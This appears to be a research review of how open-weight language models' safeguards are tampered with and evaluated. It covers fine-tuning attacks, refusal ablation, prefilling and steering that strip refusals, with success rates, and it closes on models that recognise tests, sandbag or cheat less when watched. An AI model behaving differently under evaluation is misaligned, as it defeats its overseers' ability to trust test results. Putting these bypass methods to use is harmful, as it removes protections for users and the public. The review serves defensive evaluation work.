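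Circuit breaking, also called representation rerouting, trains small adapters to disrupt the activations that harmful requests produce. The training aims to leave activations on harmless text unchanged and to move activations on harmful text to right angles with the original ones. For example, if a harmful request originally produced the activation (3, 4), training might move it to (−4, 3). The dot product of the two is 3 × (−4) + 4 × 3 = 0, so a later layer that responds to the direction (3, 4) receives no input along that direction. The knowledge may still be in the weights, though, and an attacker can try to reverse the change.

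Filtering keeps dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. They searched the data for terms associated with hazardous biology and let more than 90% of the documents through without further checks. The strictest filter removed every document with at least two flagged terms, about 8% of the pre-training documents. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the last stage of training and kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

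### What filtering withstands

The filtered models had much less knowledge of hazardous biology than an unfiltered one, and O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated abilities. They then fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models withstood this training for up to 10,000 steps, over ten times as long as models with defences added after pre-training.

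Training on unrelated Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged. Those articles could hardly have taught the model hazardous biology, so circuit breaking must have left most of that knowledge in place.

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions with the help of another AI model and included in each prompt a paper's abstract containing the answer. The filtered models did well on this open-book test. Circuit breaking made models much worse at it, so the two defences complement each other.

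This weakness may matter less than it seems, because a person who has the right paper can also read it. A model that searches for papers itself and combines what it finds is the harder case. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) say they know of no direct test of whether a large model ignorant of a field would be much worse at this than a knowledgeable one.

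Their review also suggests that filtering training data works best on whole fields of science or engineering. It has given little lasting protection against simpler tendencies, such as toxic language or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. Filtering out biology papers, for example, won't stop a model from writing a fraudulent email that claims to be from a bank, because writing one doesn't require rare knowledge.

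Even 10,000 steps does not take much time or money. O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning attacks took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips. Collecting the right training text might be harder, but Casper and colleagues think it is unclear how much that would hinder an attacker.

### Nine attacks on 21 models

TamperBench, from Hossain and colleagues, is the broadest test so far of whether models still refuse harmful requests after tampering. The team ran 40 trials with different settings for each pairing of a model and an attack, 7,560 in all. From each set of 40, they kept the most harmful result that stayed within the 10% limit on lost ability, measured on the MMLU-Pro exam. The harmfulness score depends on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was.

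In TamperBench, every model's worst score was above 0.74. The models included five hardened versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, among them one with TAR and one with circuit breakers. TamperBench didn't test data filtering.

Jailbreak-tuning was the most harmful attack on 14 of the 21 models, but its average score of 0.84 was only slightly higher than the scores for full fine-tuning (0.82) and LoRA fine-tuning (0.81) on harmful examples. Whether an evaluator uses any of these attacks matters more than which one they choose. Embedding attacks raised harmfulness much less in models with seven or eight billion weights, so an evaluator who used only embedding attacks would have thought those models much safer than they were.

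Evaluators should report accidental and deliberate tampering separately because a defense may work against only one of them. A model hardened with CRL, an extension of circuit breaking, had an average harmfulness of 0.26 after fine-tuning on harmless data, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. After malicious attacks, both averaged 0.85. CRL might therefore help a company that fine-tunes a model for customer service, but it wouldn't stop a malicious attacker.

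The post-trained Qwen3 models were generally less harmful after tampering than their base versions, which had only been through pre-training. For example, Qwen3-4B's harmfulness averaged 0.76 across the malicious attacks, compared with 0.84 for its base version. In the Llama-3 family, the post-trained models were usually more harmful than their base versions, but the difference was very small except in the model with one billion weights.

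The way the benchmark scores answers explains some of this. After tampering, the post-trained Llama models refused about as often as the base models but gave better answers to harmful requests. The post-trained Qwen models refused more often and gave worse answers. Evaluators therefore can't assume that post-training makes a model easier or harder to tamper with.

### Why the tests limit lost ability

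Without a limit on lost ability, an automated search for the most harmful result can pick a badly damaged model like the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, which would be of little use to an attacker. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *One Step to the Side*, define a successful attack by two conditions:

$$L_h(\theta') \le \tau_h \quad\text{and}\quad L_c(\theta') \le \tau_c$$

Here $\theta'$ stands for the weights after the attack. $L_h$ is low when the model gives harmful answers, and $L_c$ is low when it remains capable. The evaluator sets the thresholds $\tau_h$ and $\tau_c$.

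The second condition is essential for testing self-destructing defences, which are designed to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. One of them, SEAM, trains the model so that weight changes that make it more harmful also make it worse at ordinary tasks. An evaluator who measured only compliance would think SEAM had failed even when it worked as intended.

TamperBench's limit compares each model with itself before the attack, so it doesn't count any capability the defence had already removed. TAR had the best worst-case result of the five hardened models, 0.12 below the undefended model. But it scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Hossain and colleagues attribute eight points of the drop to answers in the wrong format and the rest to wrong answers. A 10% loss from 18% is 1.8 points, and chance alone typically moves a score near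 18% by about 1.6 points on the 560 questions they used. For TAR, the limit could therefore easily have rejected an attack that preserved the model's capability or accepted one that damaged it.

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, combine safety and ability in one score and measure both at intervals throughout a fine-tuning attack. If $S(t)$ is the model's error rate on hazardous biology questions and $C(t)$ is its average accuracy on general exams, the score is

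$$\text{TRI} = \int_0^1 S(t)\,C(t)\,dt$$

with $t$ running from 0 at the start of the attack to 1 at the end. A model with a safety of 0.9 and an ability of 0.2 throughout gets 0.18, while one with 0.6 on both gets 0.36. Measuring during the attack also separates a model that holds out for 400 steps from one that fails after 50.

TAR came last of 11 models, with a score listed as 0.145 in the paper's ranking and 0.161 in its discussion. Its average safety was 0.917, so it answered only about 8% of the hazardous questions correctly. Random guessing would get about 25% right, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer.

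The other defences scored too close together to rank. A Llama model hardened with latent adversarial training scored 0.321, an undefended Llama model 0.316, and one with circuit breakers 0.297. Each benchmark had only 100 questions, and the undefended model was a slightly newer version of Llama. A single score like this can show that a defence has ruined a model, but a model can also score higher because it does well on exam questions.

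### Why thousands of steps became hundreds

Casper and colleagues report that researchers often claim their defences resist fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but that the best defences in outside tests resist only around several hundred steps. The defence TAR shows how this gap can arise. Its developers reported that it resisted 28 attacks for up to 5,000 steps. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) re-examined TAR and another defence, RepNoise, mostly using the models and kinds of attack that the original papers had covered.

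The 28 attacks in the original test were less varied than they seemed. Twenty of those on TAR's biology safeguard fine-tuned the model on the same data with different settings. The main result was an average, which is a poor measure of a safeguard because an attacker needs only one success. If 27 attacks leave a model's accuracy at 25% and the last one restores it to 67%, the average is only 26.5%.

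The results also depended on the random seed. Qi and colleagues repeated three of the original attacks on TAR five times each, changing only the seed. The original paper reported two of them as failures and one as a partial success. In the new runs, each attack's best result was above 60% accuracy on hazardous biology, close to the score before TAR. An attack that works 30% of the time has about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent runs. The original RepNoise test had no randomness because its code kept the training examples in a fixed order.

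Some of TAR's resistance came from unstable training during the attack. The first few updates were so large that they seem to have damaged the model before it could relearn anything. When Qi and colleagues started with smaller updates, the attack worked much more reliably. A competent attacker would probably notice this problem and fix it.

The hazardous knowledge had also survived. An early TAR model scored about 25% on hazardous biology in the standard test format, no better than guessing. Without any tampering, it scored above 45% when the evaluators used its normal chat format and read its full answers. A later version fixed this weakness but became too reluctant to answer harmless biology questions. Fine-tuning that later version on data the developers wanted it to remember still restored much of the hazardous knowledge.

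Qi and colleagues recommend narrower claims, like those made for burglar-resistant safes. A TL-15 rating means a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. Some AI defences could earn a similar rating. In one TamperBench experiment, a defence called Booster cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score after a short, weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07. After the full-strength attack, the model's score was at least 0.82 with every version of the defences tested in that experiment.

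Zloczower and colleagues went further. They surveyed 15 defences and designed an attack around an assumption most of the developers had made, that an attacker trains only for harmful answers. Their attacker also trains the model to keep its ordinary abilities. This helps the model avoid self-destruction, and it can also steer the training around the obstacles that other defences place near the original weights.

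They tested six defences without tuning the attack to each one. The share of harmful answers rose by 20 to 74 percentage points, and general ability mostly stayed about the same. A 20-point rise is weak support for their claim to have broken every defence, but several rises were around 70 points. They conjecture that an attacker can eventually unlock any ability that remains in the model.

If they are right, filtering has the best chance of holding up in outside tests, because it leaves less for an attack to recover. But the team that built the filter produced the 10,000-step result itself, and none of these outside tests included filtering.

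### Attacks that skip fine-tuning

Defences such as TAR and SEAM mainly address fine-tuning, but an attacker with the weights can use easier methods. Kuo and colleagues tried refusal ablation and prefilling, which forces the model's answer to begin with a few compliant words. They report that these attacks raised success rates on safeguarded models from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. The one higher starting rate was for TAR, which complied with 29% of requests on one of the three benchmarks before these attacks.

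Ablation was far more effective than prefilling on the larger models. On the BeaverTails benchmark, it raised SEAM's rate of harmful answers from 2% to 73% and TAR's from 5% to 26%. However, the team tried up to 96 versions of the edit on each request and counted a success if any of them worked, which gives a judge many chances to make a mistake. If the judge wrongly labeled 1% of safe answers harmful, and its mistakes were independent, a request would have a 62% chance of at least one false success in 96 tries.

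The results for a single edit, chosen on separate requests, are therefore more informative. One edit still got harmful answers from SEAM 58% of the time, so SEAM clearly failed. For TAR the figure was 6%, hardly above the 5% without an attack. On another benchmark, AdvBench, one edit raised TAR's rate from 4% to 30%. An attacker with the weights can make 96 attempts, but a fair comparison would give the unedited model 96 attempts too.

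*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 conference paper, also tested two attacks that need no training. One combined malicious system prompts with prefilling, and the other was refusal ablation. The three models were Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that had received safety training during pre-training, and a small Llama model with a self-destructing defence. Harmful responses increased substantially, even though some of the safeguards were meant to resist harmful fine-tuning.

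Steering gave similar results on a larger set of hardened models. Chen, Dong and Xie (2026) tested 12 models on 200 harmful requests in *Adaptive Probe-based Steering for Robust LLM Jailbreaking*, and their method raised the average harmfulness score from 6% to 70%. Five older steering methods had averaged between 2% and 24% on the same models. An evaluator who used only the older methods would have concluded that most of the models resisted steering.

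Circuit breakers did badly, although earlier work had reported that they withstood attacks that change activations. Three automated judges gave the steered circuit-breaker version of Llama-3 scores of 0.70, 0.83 and 0.91. TAR was the most resistant model, with scores of 0.32, 0.24 and 0.50. Chen and colleagues think this is because TAR trains against changes to all the weights, but a loss of general ability could also have lowered its scores.

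They found that this explanation applied to R2D2, the second most resistant model, which often claimed it couldn't help even with harmless requests. After they adapted the attack to R2D2, the scores rose from 0.31–0.64 to 0.74–0.87.

### One defence, two different results

Kuo and colleagues also built a defence against ablation, called abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). It follows the same idea as TAR but simulates ablation during training instead of fine-tuning. They then attacked several versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in both ways. The table shows how often each version gave harmful answers:

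| Defence | After fine-tuning | After refusal ablation |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| TAR and ART together | 43.0% | 67.0% |

ART ranks first against ablation but appears to do nothing against fine-tuning, so an evaluator who tested only one of these attacks would misjudge it. TAR gives some protection against both, but its 83% after ablation is far above the 26% in the team's main comparison on the same benchmark. The result seems to depend heavily on how the defence is trained or the attack is run. In one test, ART training also raised the share of harmless requests that a small Gemma model refused from zero to 11%.

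This is the best argument against choosing one internal attack as the standard test. Che and colleagues had already found, across 65 unlearned models, that the stronger fine-tuning attacks behaved differently from the rest. Hardening makes the problem worse, because a developer who knows which attack the evaluator will use can train against only that one. A useful set of attacks would include prompts, prefilling, ablation or steering, and fine-tuning on both harmful and harmless data, with several runs of each.

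Evaluators also need to try attacks together, because their combined effect is hard to predict. In Kuo and colleagues' main comparison, adding prefilling to ablation lowered the attack success rate against TAR on AdvBench from 62% to 43%. But in O'Brien and colleagues' tests, models with the strongest defence, filtering plus circuit breaking, resisted fine-tuning and the open-book test separately, while none of the models resisted the two together.

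## Does a successful internal attack reveal a real weakness?

A successful internal attack on an open-weight model usually reveals a real weakness, because anyone who downloads the model can repeat the attack. For a closed model, the attack matters mainly as evidence of what some undiscovered prompt could do. That evidence is open to serious doubt, because steering may put the model into a state that no prompt can produce, and fine-tuning may teach it something it didn't know.

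### Can a prompt produce a steered activation?

In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu prove that steering almost surely gives a model activations that no prompt would produce. Their proof starts with the fact that prompts are strings of tokens, so they form a countable set (they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on). Each prompt produces one activation at a given layer and token position. The possible activations are lists of real numbers, and there are too many of these to number in this way, so almost none of them come from a prompt.

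This isn't yet a proof. The steering vector comes from the model's own activations, and it might happen to carry one prompt's activation exactly onto another's. The team therefore studies the squared distance

$$g(\Theta) = \big\| a'(\Theta) - \big(a(\Theta) + v(\Theta)\big) \big\|^2$$

where $\Theta$ stands for the model's weights, $v$ for the steering vector, $a$ for the activation in the steered run just before the vector goes in, and $a'$ for the ordinary activation of some other prompt. A match means that $g = 0$. Under the team's assumptions, $g$ is a very smooth function of the weights, of a kind that is either zero everywhere or zero so rarely that randomly drawn weights have no chance of landing on a zero. It is then enough to find one set of weights for which $g$ isn't zero, and the team constructs one for each case.

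The first of three theorems shows that if the weights and the steering vector are both random, the probability of a match is zero. The second shows the same for a difference-of-means vector, as long as the two sets of prompts behind it aren't artificially uniform in length or wording. The third shows that if someone chooses a vector to force a match at one token, the activations almost surely differ at the next. The proofs assume that the model's MLPs use a smooth function and that its weights were randomly initialized. Extending the results to trained models relies on earlier work showing that ordinary training keeps different prompts' activations distinct.

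### Why the proof leaves room for a jailbreak

An activation that no prompt produces can still be extremely close to one that a prompt does produce. Suppose that prompts could produce every multiple of 0.001 between 0 and 1, and no other number. A number picked at random from that range would almost surely equal none of them, but it would always be within 0.0005 of one. The proof also applies to steering vectors of any size. Adding a random vector a billionth of the usual length would still give an activation that no prompt produces, though it would hardly affect the model's answers.

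The proof also assumes infinitely precise numbers, but computers round. A list of 2,048 numbers stored in 16 bits each can take at most $2^{32{,}768} \approx 10^{9{,}864}$ values. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{10{,}000}$ prompts of 2,000 tokens, so some of those prompts must share an activation. Counting therefore can't rule out a prompt that matches a steered activation on a real computer, though it doesn't show that one exists. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover this rounding, and they leave near matches to later work.

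Evaluators care about harmful answers, though, and a prompt could elicit one without bringing the model close to the steered state. In the toy model with two numbers, one for the task and one for refusal, the phishing request produced (4, 3) and steering changed it to (4, 0). Suppose a long role-play prompt produces (9, 0.5). Its distance from the steered state is $\sqrt{5^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 5.0$, farther than the original refused request, which is 3 away. The model still writes the email because the refusal number is low.

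### How far the experiments close the gap

Mishra and colleagues studied three small chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 1 billion weights each. They steered the models away from refusal on ten prompts and towards an "evil" persona on ten others. They then used an inversion algorithm to search for a prompt that would produce each set of steered activations. Starting at the first position, the algorithm tries every token in the vocabulary, keeps the one whose activation matches, and moves on to the next position.

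The algorithm recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations, but it failed at the first token on every steered prompt. When the team made it accept the nearest token, it mostly reconstructed the original prompt, and the unsteered model responded normally to the reconstruction. A four-bit version of the Llama model, with heavily rounded weights, gave similar results.

This search had little chance of finding a jailbreak. The first position has only as many ordinary activations as the vocabulary has tokens, and the algorithm assumes that the unknown prompt is exactly as long as the original, while most jailbreaks add text.

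The team tested longer prompts by placing up to 64 harmful requests with compliant answers before the test request. With 32 or 64 of these examples, the Llama model often stopped refusing, but its activations were further from the steered ones than they had been with no examples. The team concludes that long prompts and steering lead to similar behavior by different means. That may be right, but the distance includes every difference in the activations, even those caused only by the prompt's length. It can't show whether the refusal signal fell in both cases, as it did when Arditi and colleagues appended a jailbreak string to a request.

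In a smaller test, the Llama model copied a steered answer word for word from its prompt, but its activations didn't match those from the steered run. This shows directly that different internal states can produce the same text, though it wasn't a real jailbreak because the prompt already contained the answer.

For evaluators, the most useful experiment compares how often the attacks succeed. The team gave seven models 572 harmful requests and forced each answer to begin with one compliant word, which a user can do only if the interface allows it. The table shows how often each model complied:

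| Model | No attack | Forced opening | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 55.9% | 99.7% | 100.0% |
| Gemma-3-270M | 49.8% | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 47.7% | 77.4% | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.1% | 96.0% | 98.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.7% | 98.1% | 100.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| Llama-3-8B with latent adversarial training | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.0% |

For the first six models, steering would have correctly warned evaluators about a very simple attack. The hardened model at the bottom fully resisted the forced opening but complied 91% of the time under steering. That result is a false alarm if no better prompt would work, which one failed attack can't establish. The percentages are also rough, because the team counted any answer without a common refusal phrase as compliance. The high rates with no attack suggest that this check missed some refusals.

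The theorems don't contradict the correlations that Che and colleagues found between internal and input attacks on unlearned models. Some of those internal attacks could also put the model into states that no prompt can produce, so an attack can be informative even if it reaches such a state. The evidence is much weaker for refusal, which Mishra and colleagues mostly studied, because Che and colleagues found no reliable correlation among their nine refusal models. If steering breaks a closed model's refusals, evaluators have a good reason to search harder for a prompt that does the same, but they haven't shown that one exists.

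Steering would be better evidence of a real weakness if it stayed closer to what prompts do. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) describes how to calculate a prompt's effect on activations by recording them for an answer with extra instructions in the prompt, then subtracting the activations for the same answer without those instructions. Evaluators could measure how large these changes are for real prompts and give less weight to attacks that need a much larger change.

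### Did the training reveal the ability or teach it?

Fine-tuning raises a different problem. If a model's score on a biology exam jumps when it is fine-tuned after unlearning, the knowledge may have survived the unlearning, or the fine-tuning may have supplied it. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that a gain alone doesn't show which happened, and that researchers should ask whether training made an already accessible behaviour more likely or extended what the model could reach. Some cases fall in between. If a model gives the right answer once in 1,000 tries, a patient user can already get it, even though training might raise the rate to 90%.

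If an attack needed very little training, that is one clue that it revealed an ability the model already had. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) explain in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* why a single example can be enough to do this. A model asked "What is 2 + 2?" could reasonably answer "4" or "a simple addition problem". One training example shows which kind of answer the task calls for, and the model can then give that kind of answer for every other sum it knows how to do. Unrelated facts take longer to teach because the training data has to contain each one. If each example covers one of 100 equally likely facts, it takes about 519 examples on average for all of them to appear.

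Donoway and colleagues measure how much a model learned from $n$ training examples with

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(\ell_i - L_{\text{test}}\big)$$

where $\ell_i$ is the model's error on example $i$ just before training on it, in bits, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the finished model's average error on new examples. Suppose that two models both start with an error of 3 bits and finish at 1 bit. The first has errors of 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1 on five examples, which gives 2 bits. The second has errors of 3, 3, 2.5, 2 and 1.5, which gives 7 bits. (These numbers are invented.) The second model had to absorb more information to improve by the same amount, which suggests teaching. The result also depends on the training algorithm, and learning the format of the answers can distort it early on.

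Real unlearned models can regain lost performance very quickly. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, cite an experiment in which a model scored 64.4% on hazardous biology before unlearning with RMU, 29.9% afterwards, and 62.4% after training on five examples from outside the material it was meant to forget. Five examples can't contain the answers to a test of nearly 1,300 questions, so the training probably revealed knowledge the model still had. But no particular number of training steps separates revealing knowledge from teaching it, and some defences slow fine-tuning without removing any knowledge.

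### Training data that doesn't contain the answers

Evaluators can also choose training data that couldn't have taught the ability. *BLUR* (2025), an unlearning benchmark, requires that the training data not contain the information needed to answer the test questions, though it can cover related subjects. If a model recovers hazardous biology knowledge after training on general college biology, it probably still had the hazardous knowledge before that training.

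The evidence is stronger when the training data is further in subject from the knowledge it restores. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) tested models that had unlearned both hazardous biology and hacking, and found that training on either subject restored knowledge of the other. Hacking material doesn't teach biology, so the training must have undone something that was suppressing both. O'Brien and colleagues found that unrelated encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but similar text didn't restore the knowledge in these models. Failing to restore knowledge with unrelated data therefore doesn't show that the knowledge is gone.

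In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) collected facts that can't be worked out from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events, and had Llama 3 8B unlearn all of them. They then retrained the model on 628 of the facts and tested it on 157 held-out ones. If unlearning had removed the facts, relearning some of them wouldn't help the model recall the rest.

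Retraining helped a great deal in recovering facts from pre-training. With all three unlearning methods, the retrained models reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. This ratio somewhat overstates recovery, because a model can get some answers right by guessing. If the original model scores 70% on four-choice questions, a model that guesses gets 25%, which counts as a recovery rate of 36%.

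Deeb and Roger also checked their method on a model they knew still contained the facts. They trained only the first half of its layers on random birthdays, then froze those layers and trained the second half to suppress some of the birthdays. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on a subset brought it back to 83%.

Testing on held-out questions can still miss knowledge if a model hides each fact separately. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), attackers who trained an unlearned model on part of the forgotten material recovered little beyond that part. We would expect this result if the rest was gone, but also if the model had suppressed each fact separately. Held-out questions also work poorly for skills, since practising some programming problems teaches a model to solve others.

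### The same training on a model that never knew

The most direct control is to give the same training to a model that never had the knowledge. Feng and colleagues did this with Phi-1.5, which is older than a popular set of questions about 200 invented authors and so couldn't have learned anything about them. They trained it on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions and tested it on questions about different authors. Its accuracy still rose significantly, apparently because the training questions contained patterns that helped it guess. An evaluator who saw the same rise in an unlearned model could easily mistake it for recovered knowledge.

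Deeb and Roger's birthday dataset passed a similar check. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored at most 31.2% on the held-out ones, not far above guessing. However, an early version of the dataset gave some names two different birthdays. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* explains that fixing this error reversed the result for the birthdays. In the corrected paper, the researchers could not recover the birthdays after using two unlearning methods, but they could still recover most of them after using RMU. The results for facts from pre-training didn't change. Facts that researchers add by fine-tuning may be easier to remove, so a test that uses only such facts could make unlearning look more effective than it is.

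Suppose an evaluator trains three models on the same harmless biology text and gets these results on held-out questions. All the numbers are invented:

| Model | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 70% | 0 points |
| Unlearned | 26% | 62% | 36 points |
| Never had the knowledge | 25% | 34% | 9 points |

The control model gained 9 points, perhaps from learning the format or from clues in the questions. Subtracting those 9 points from the 36-point gain leaves 27 as the best estimate of how much the training revealed. If the control had risen to 58%, a gain of 33 points, the remaining 3 points would have given the evaluator almost no evidence that any knowledge had survived.

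The subtraction relies on both models learning equally well from the training. An unlearned model may retain background knowledge of a subject and so learn new facts faster than the control, which would make the estimate too high.

Comparing against the control can also lead to different conclusions on different datasets. *UNO* (2025) applied the control to image generators. After retraining, the unlearned models produced fewer forgotten images than the control on handwritten digits, but more on celebrity faces.

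Training a control for a frontier model from scratch would usually be too expensive. The closest equivalent among language models is O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, whose biology scores didn't rise after training on Wikipedia, although the same training undid circuit breaking.

Prompts can supply answers too. Feng and colleagues calculate that an optimised prompt of 100 tokens can hold about 1,500 bits, slightly more than the 1,430 bits they estimate are needed to encode enough answers to score 55% on the biology test. A prompt that can hold the answers doesn't necessarily contain them, especially if fewer than ten questions were used to optimise it. They also overtrained a copy of a small Llama model on the test and used the copy to design a prompt, which raised the original model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%. Some of the test's content may have leaked into the prompt, or the prompt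 may have helped the model use what it already knew. Either way, evaluators need the same controls for optimised prompts as for fine-tuning.

### The case for testing beyond expected loads

Engineers have a number for the margin in Che and colleagues' building analogy, the safety factor:

$$\text{safety factor} = \frac{\text{load at which the part fails}}{\text{greatest load expected in use}}$$

A cable that breaks at 5,000 kg and never has to carry more than 1,000 kg has a safety factor of 5. The calculation works because both loads are weights and engineers know how cables respond to weight. Nobody knows how many hours of jailbreaking correspond to 16 steps of fine-tuning, so we can't calculate a similar safety factor for a model. A model that fails after 50 steps is harder to tamper with than one that fails after 16, but it doesn't necessarily have three times the safety margin against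 prompts.

The kind of stress a test applies matters as well as the amount. Che and colleagues' internal attacks generally didn't outperform Cascade, a multi-turn attack, so their test wasn't reliably harsher than the multi-turn attacks a model could face in real use.

Evaluators could test whether a model's resistance to internal attacks predicts how hard it is to jailbreak. They could take models for which they already know how long red-teamers needed to find a jailbreak, attack each one internally with increasing strength, and record the weakest attack that works. If models that took longer to jailbreak also withstand stronger internal attacks, then running the same test on a new model would give some evidence of how hard it is to jailbreak.

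*Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a possible starting point, the "safety basin" of Peng and colleagues. This is the region of possible weights in which an aligned model's safeguards still work. Peng and colleagues measure how well the model withstands changes to its weights, which gives a margin against tampering, but someone would still have to show that this margin predicts resistance to prompts.

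### False alarms and damaged models

For a closed model, a false alarm is an internal attack that succeeds when no practical prompt would. How often this happens depends on how many models the attack breaks. Suppose 20 of 100 models have a jailbreak that a determined user could find, and an internal attack breaks 19 of those 20 but also 72 of the other 80. Only 19 of the 91 models it breaks, or 21%, have such a jailbreak. A successful attack therefore raises the evaluator's estimate that a model has one only from 20% to 21%.

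Only nine of these hypothetical models withstand the attack, and one of them has a jailbreak. For a model that passes, the chance of a jailbreak falls from 20% to 11%. When an attack breaks nearly every model, an evaluator learns something useful only about the few that survive. A weaker attack that broke half of the models could be more informative, even if it missed some of the vulnerable ones.

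Other false alarms come from damaged models. When Mishra and colleagues steered their Llama and Gemma models towards the evil persona at the strength recommended for Qwen, the models produced garbage, so they halved the strength. An automated check that looks only for refusal phrases would have counted that garbage as compliance. TamperBench guards against this mistake by limiting how much ability a model can lose. Deeb and Roger set a similar limit for unlearning by including in their main results only models whose accuracy on material they were meant to keep fell by no more than 5%.

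### Do fine-tuning and prompts work in the same way?

An internal attack would be a better guide to undiscovered prompts if both exploited the same weakness inside the model. Che and colleagues warn that they may not. They cite *No Two Devils Alike* (Leong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), which found large differences even between two fine-tuning attacks. One attack trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten harmful examples, and the other trained it on ten examples that gave the model an obedient identity. Both raised average harmfulness from about 1 to 4.5 on a five-point scale.

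The two attacks had different effects inside the model. In the original model, a simple classifier could tell harmful requests from harmless ones from about layer 14 onwards. Harmful fine-tuning made the classifier much less accurate beyond layer 19, while identity training left its accuracy almost unchanged. Harmful fine-tuning also reduced the scores of typical refusal openings, such as "Sorry", about twice as much as identity training did. But when Leong and colleagues forced answers to begin with a refusal, the identity-trained model was more likely than the harmfully fine-tuned one to go on to give unsafe content.

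The model may still have represented harm after training, even though the classifier's accuracy dropped. The team built the classifier from the original model's activations, so it could miss a signal that had moved to a different direction. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* found that late-layer activations still separated harmful from benign requests very well after harmful fine-tuning. The studies used different models, so both findings may be correct.

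Leong and colleagues didn't compare fine-tuning with prompts, but Qi and colleagues provide some evidence on that comparison. The system prompt they used for identity training usually failed to jailbreak the original GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2 models, but it worked after fine-tuning on ten examples. This is little evidence about whether the original models already had the knowledge to answer, but it clearly shows that testing a fine-tuned model can exaggerate the danger a particular prompt poses with the released model.

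The success rates of two attacks that work differently can still be correlated, but the correlation could fail when a developer adds a defence that blocks only one of them. Latent adversarial training may have had this effect on the hardened Llama model, which never complied after a forced opening but complied 91% of the time under steering. Before evaluators could use internal attacks to predict how well a new defence resists prompt attacks, they would have to test both kinds of attack on models that use it.

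## Can white-box tests expose a model that behaves differently when tested?

White-box tests can sometimes expose such a model. Several Claude models misbehaved slightly more often when Anthropic suppressed internal signs that they recognized a test. Fine-tuning has usually recovered abilities that researchers taught models to hide. Neither method can yet show that a model isn't hiding abilities or bad behavior.

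### Why more of the same tests don't help

Suppose a model recognises a share $q$ of an evaluator's scenarios as tests. It misbehaves at a rate $b_{\text{test}}$ in those, and at a rate $b_{\text{real}}$ in the ones it takes for real use. The evaluator observes

$$r = q\,b_{\text{test}} + (1-q)\,b_{\text{real}}$$

If $q$ is 90%, $b_{\text{test}}$ is zero and $b_{\text{real}}$ is 10%, the observed rate is 1%. An evaluator who runs 100 scenarios then has a 37% chance of seeing no misbehaviour. If $q$ rises to 99%, the observed rate falls to 0.1%. Running 100,000 scenarios would measure that rate precisely, but it would still be only a hundredth of $b_{\text{real}}$. Sandbagging distorts ability tests in a similar way, by producing a misleadingly low score.

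Models already recognise many tests. Joe O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Recognition does no harm if the model acts the same in tests as in real use ($b_{\text{test}} = b_{\text{real}}$), but evaluators often can't tell whether it does. Fortune (2025) reports that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, couldn't rule out that evaluation awareness partly explained Claude Sonnet 4.5's low deception rates.

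Prompts alone can give an evaluator some evidence of whether a model behaves differently when tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) describes a test environment in which Claude Fable 5.2 often cheated. When peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same line made almost no difference for Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one environment, and Fable 5.2 may have taken the line as a hint about how to behave, but the fall is large.

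Convincing a model that it isn't being tested is harder than convincing it that it is. The model has little reason to believe a prompt that says this isn't a test, and raising the subject may make it more suspicious. This is the main reason to examine the model's internals.

### Finding the signal

In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) looked inside Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model, for a signal that it was being tested. They used difference-of-means vectors to read the model's activations, but did not steer with them. They built their chosen vector from yes or no answers to simple questions about whether the model was being tested. It separated test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUC of 0.816, compared with 0.517 for random vectors and 0.584 for a classifier that used only prompt length. A vector built from yes and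 no answers alone reached 0.682, so part of the signal may be unrelated to testing.

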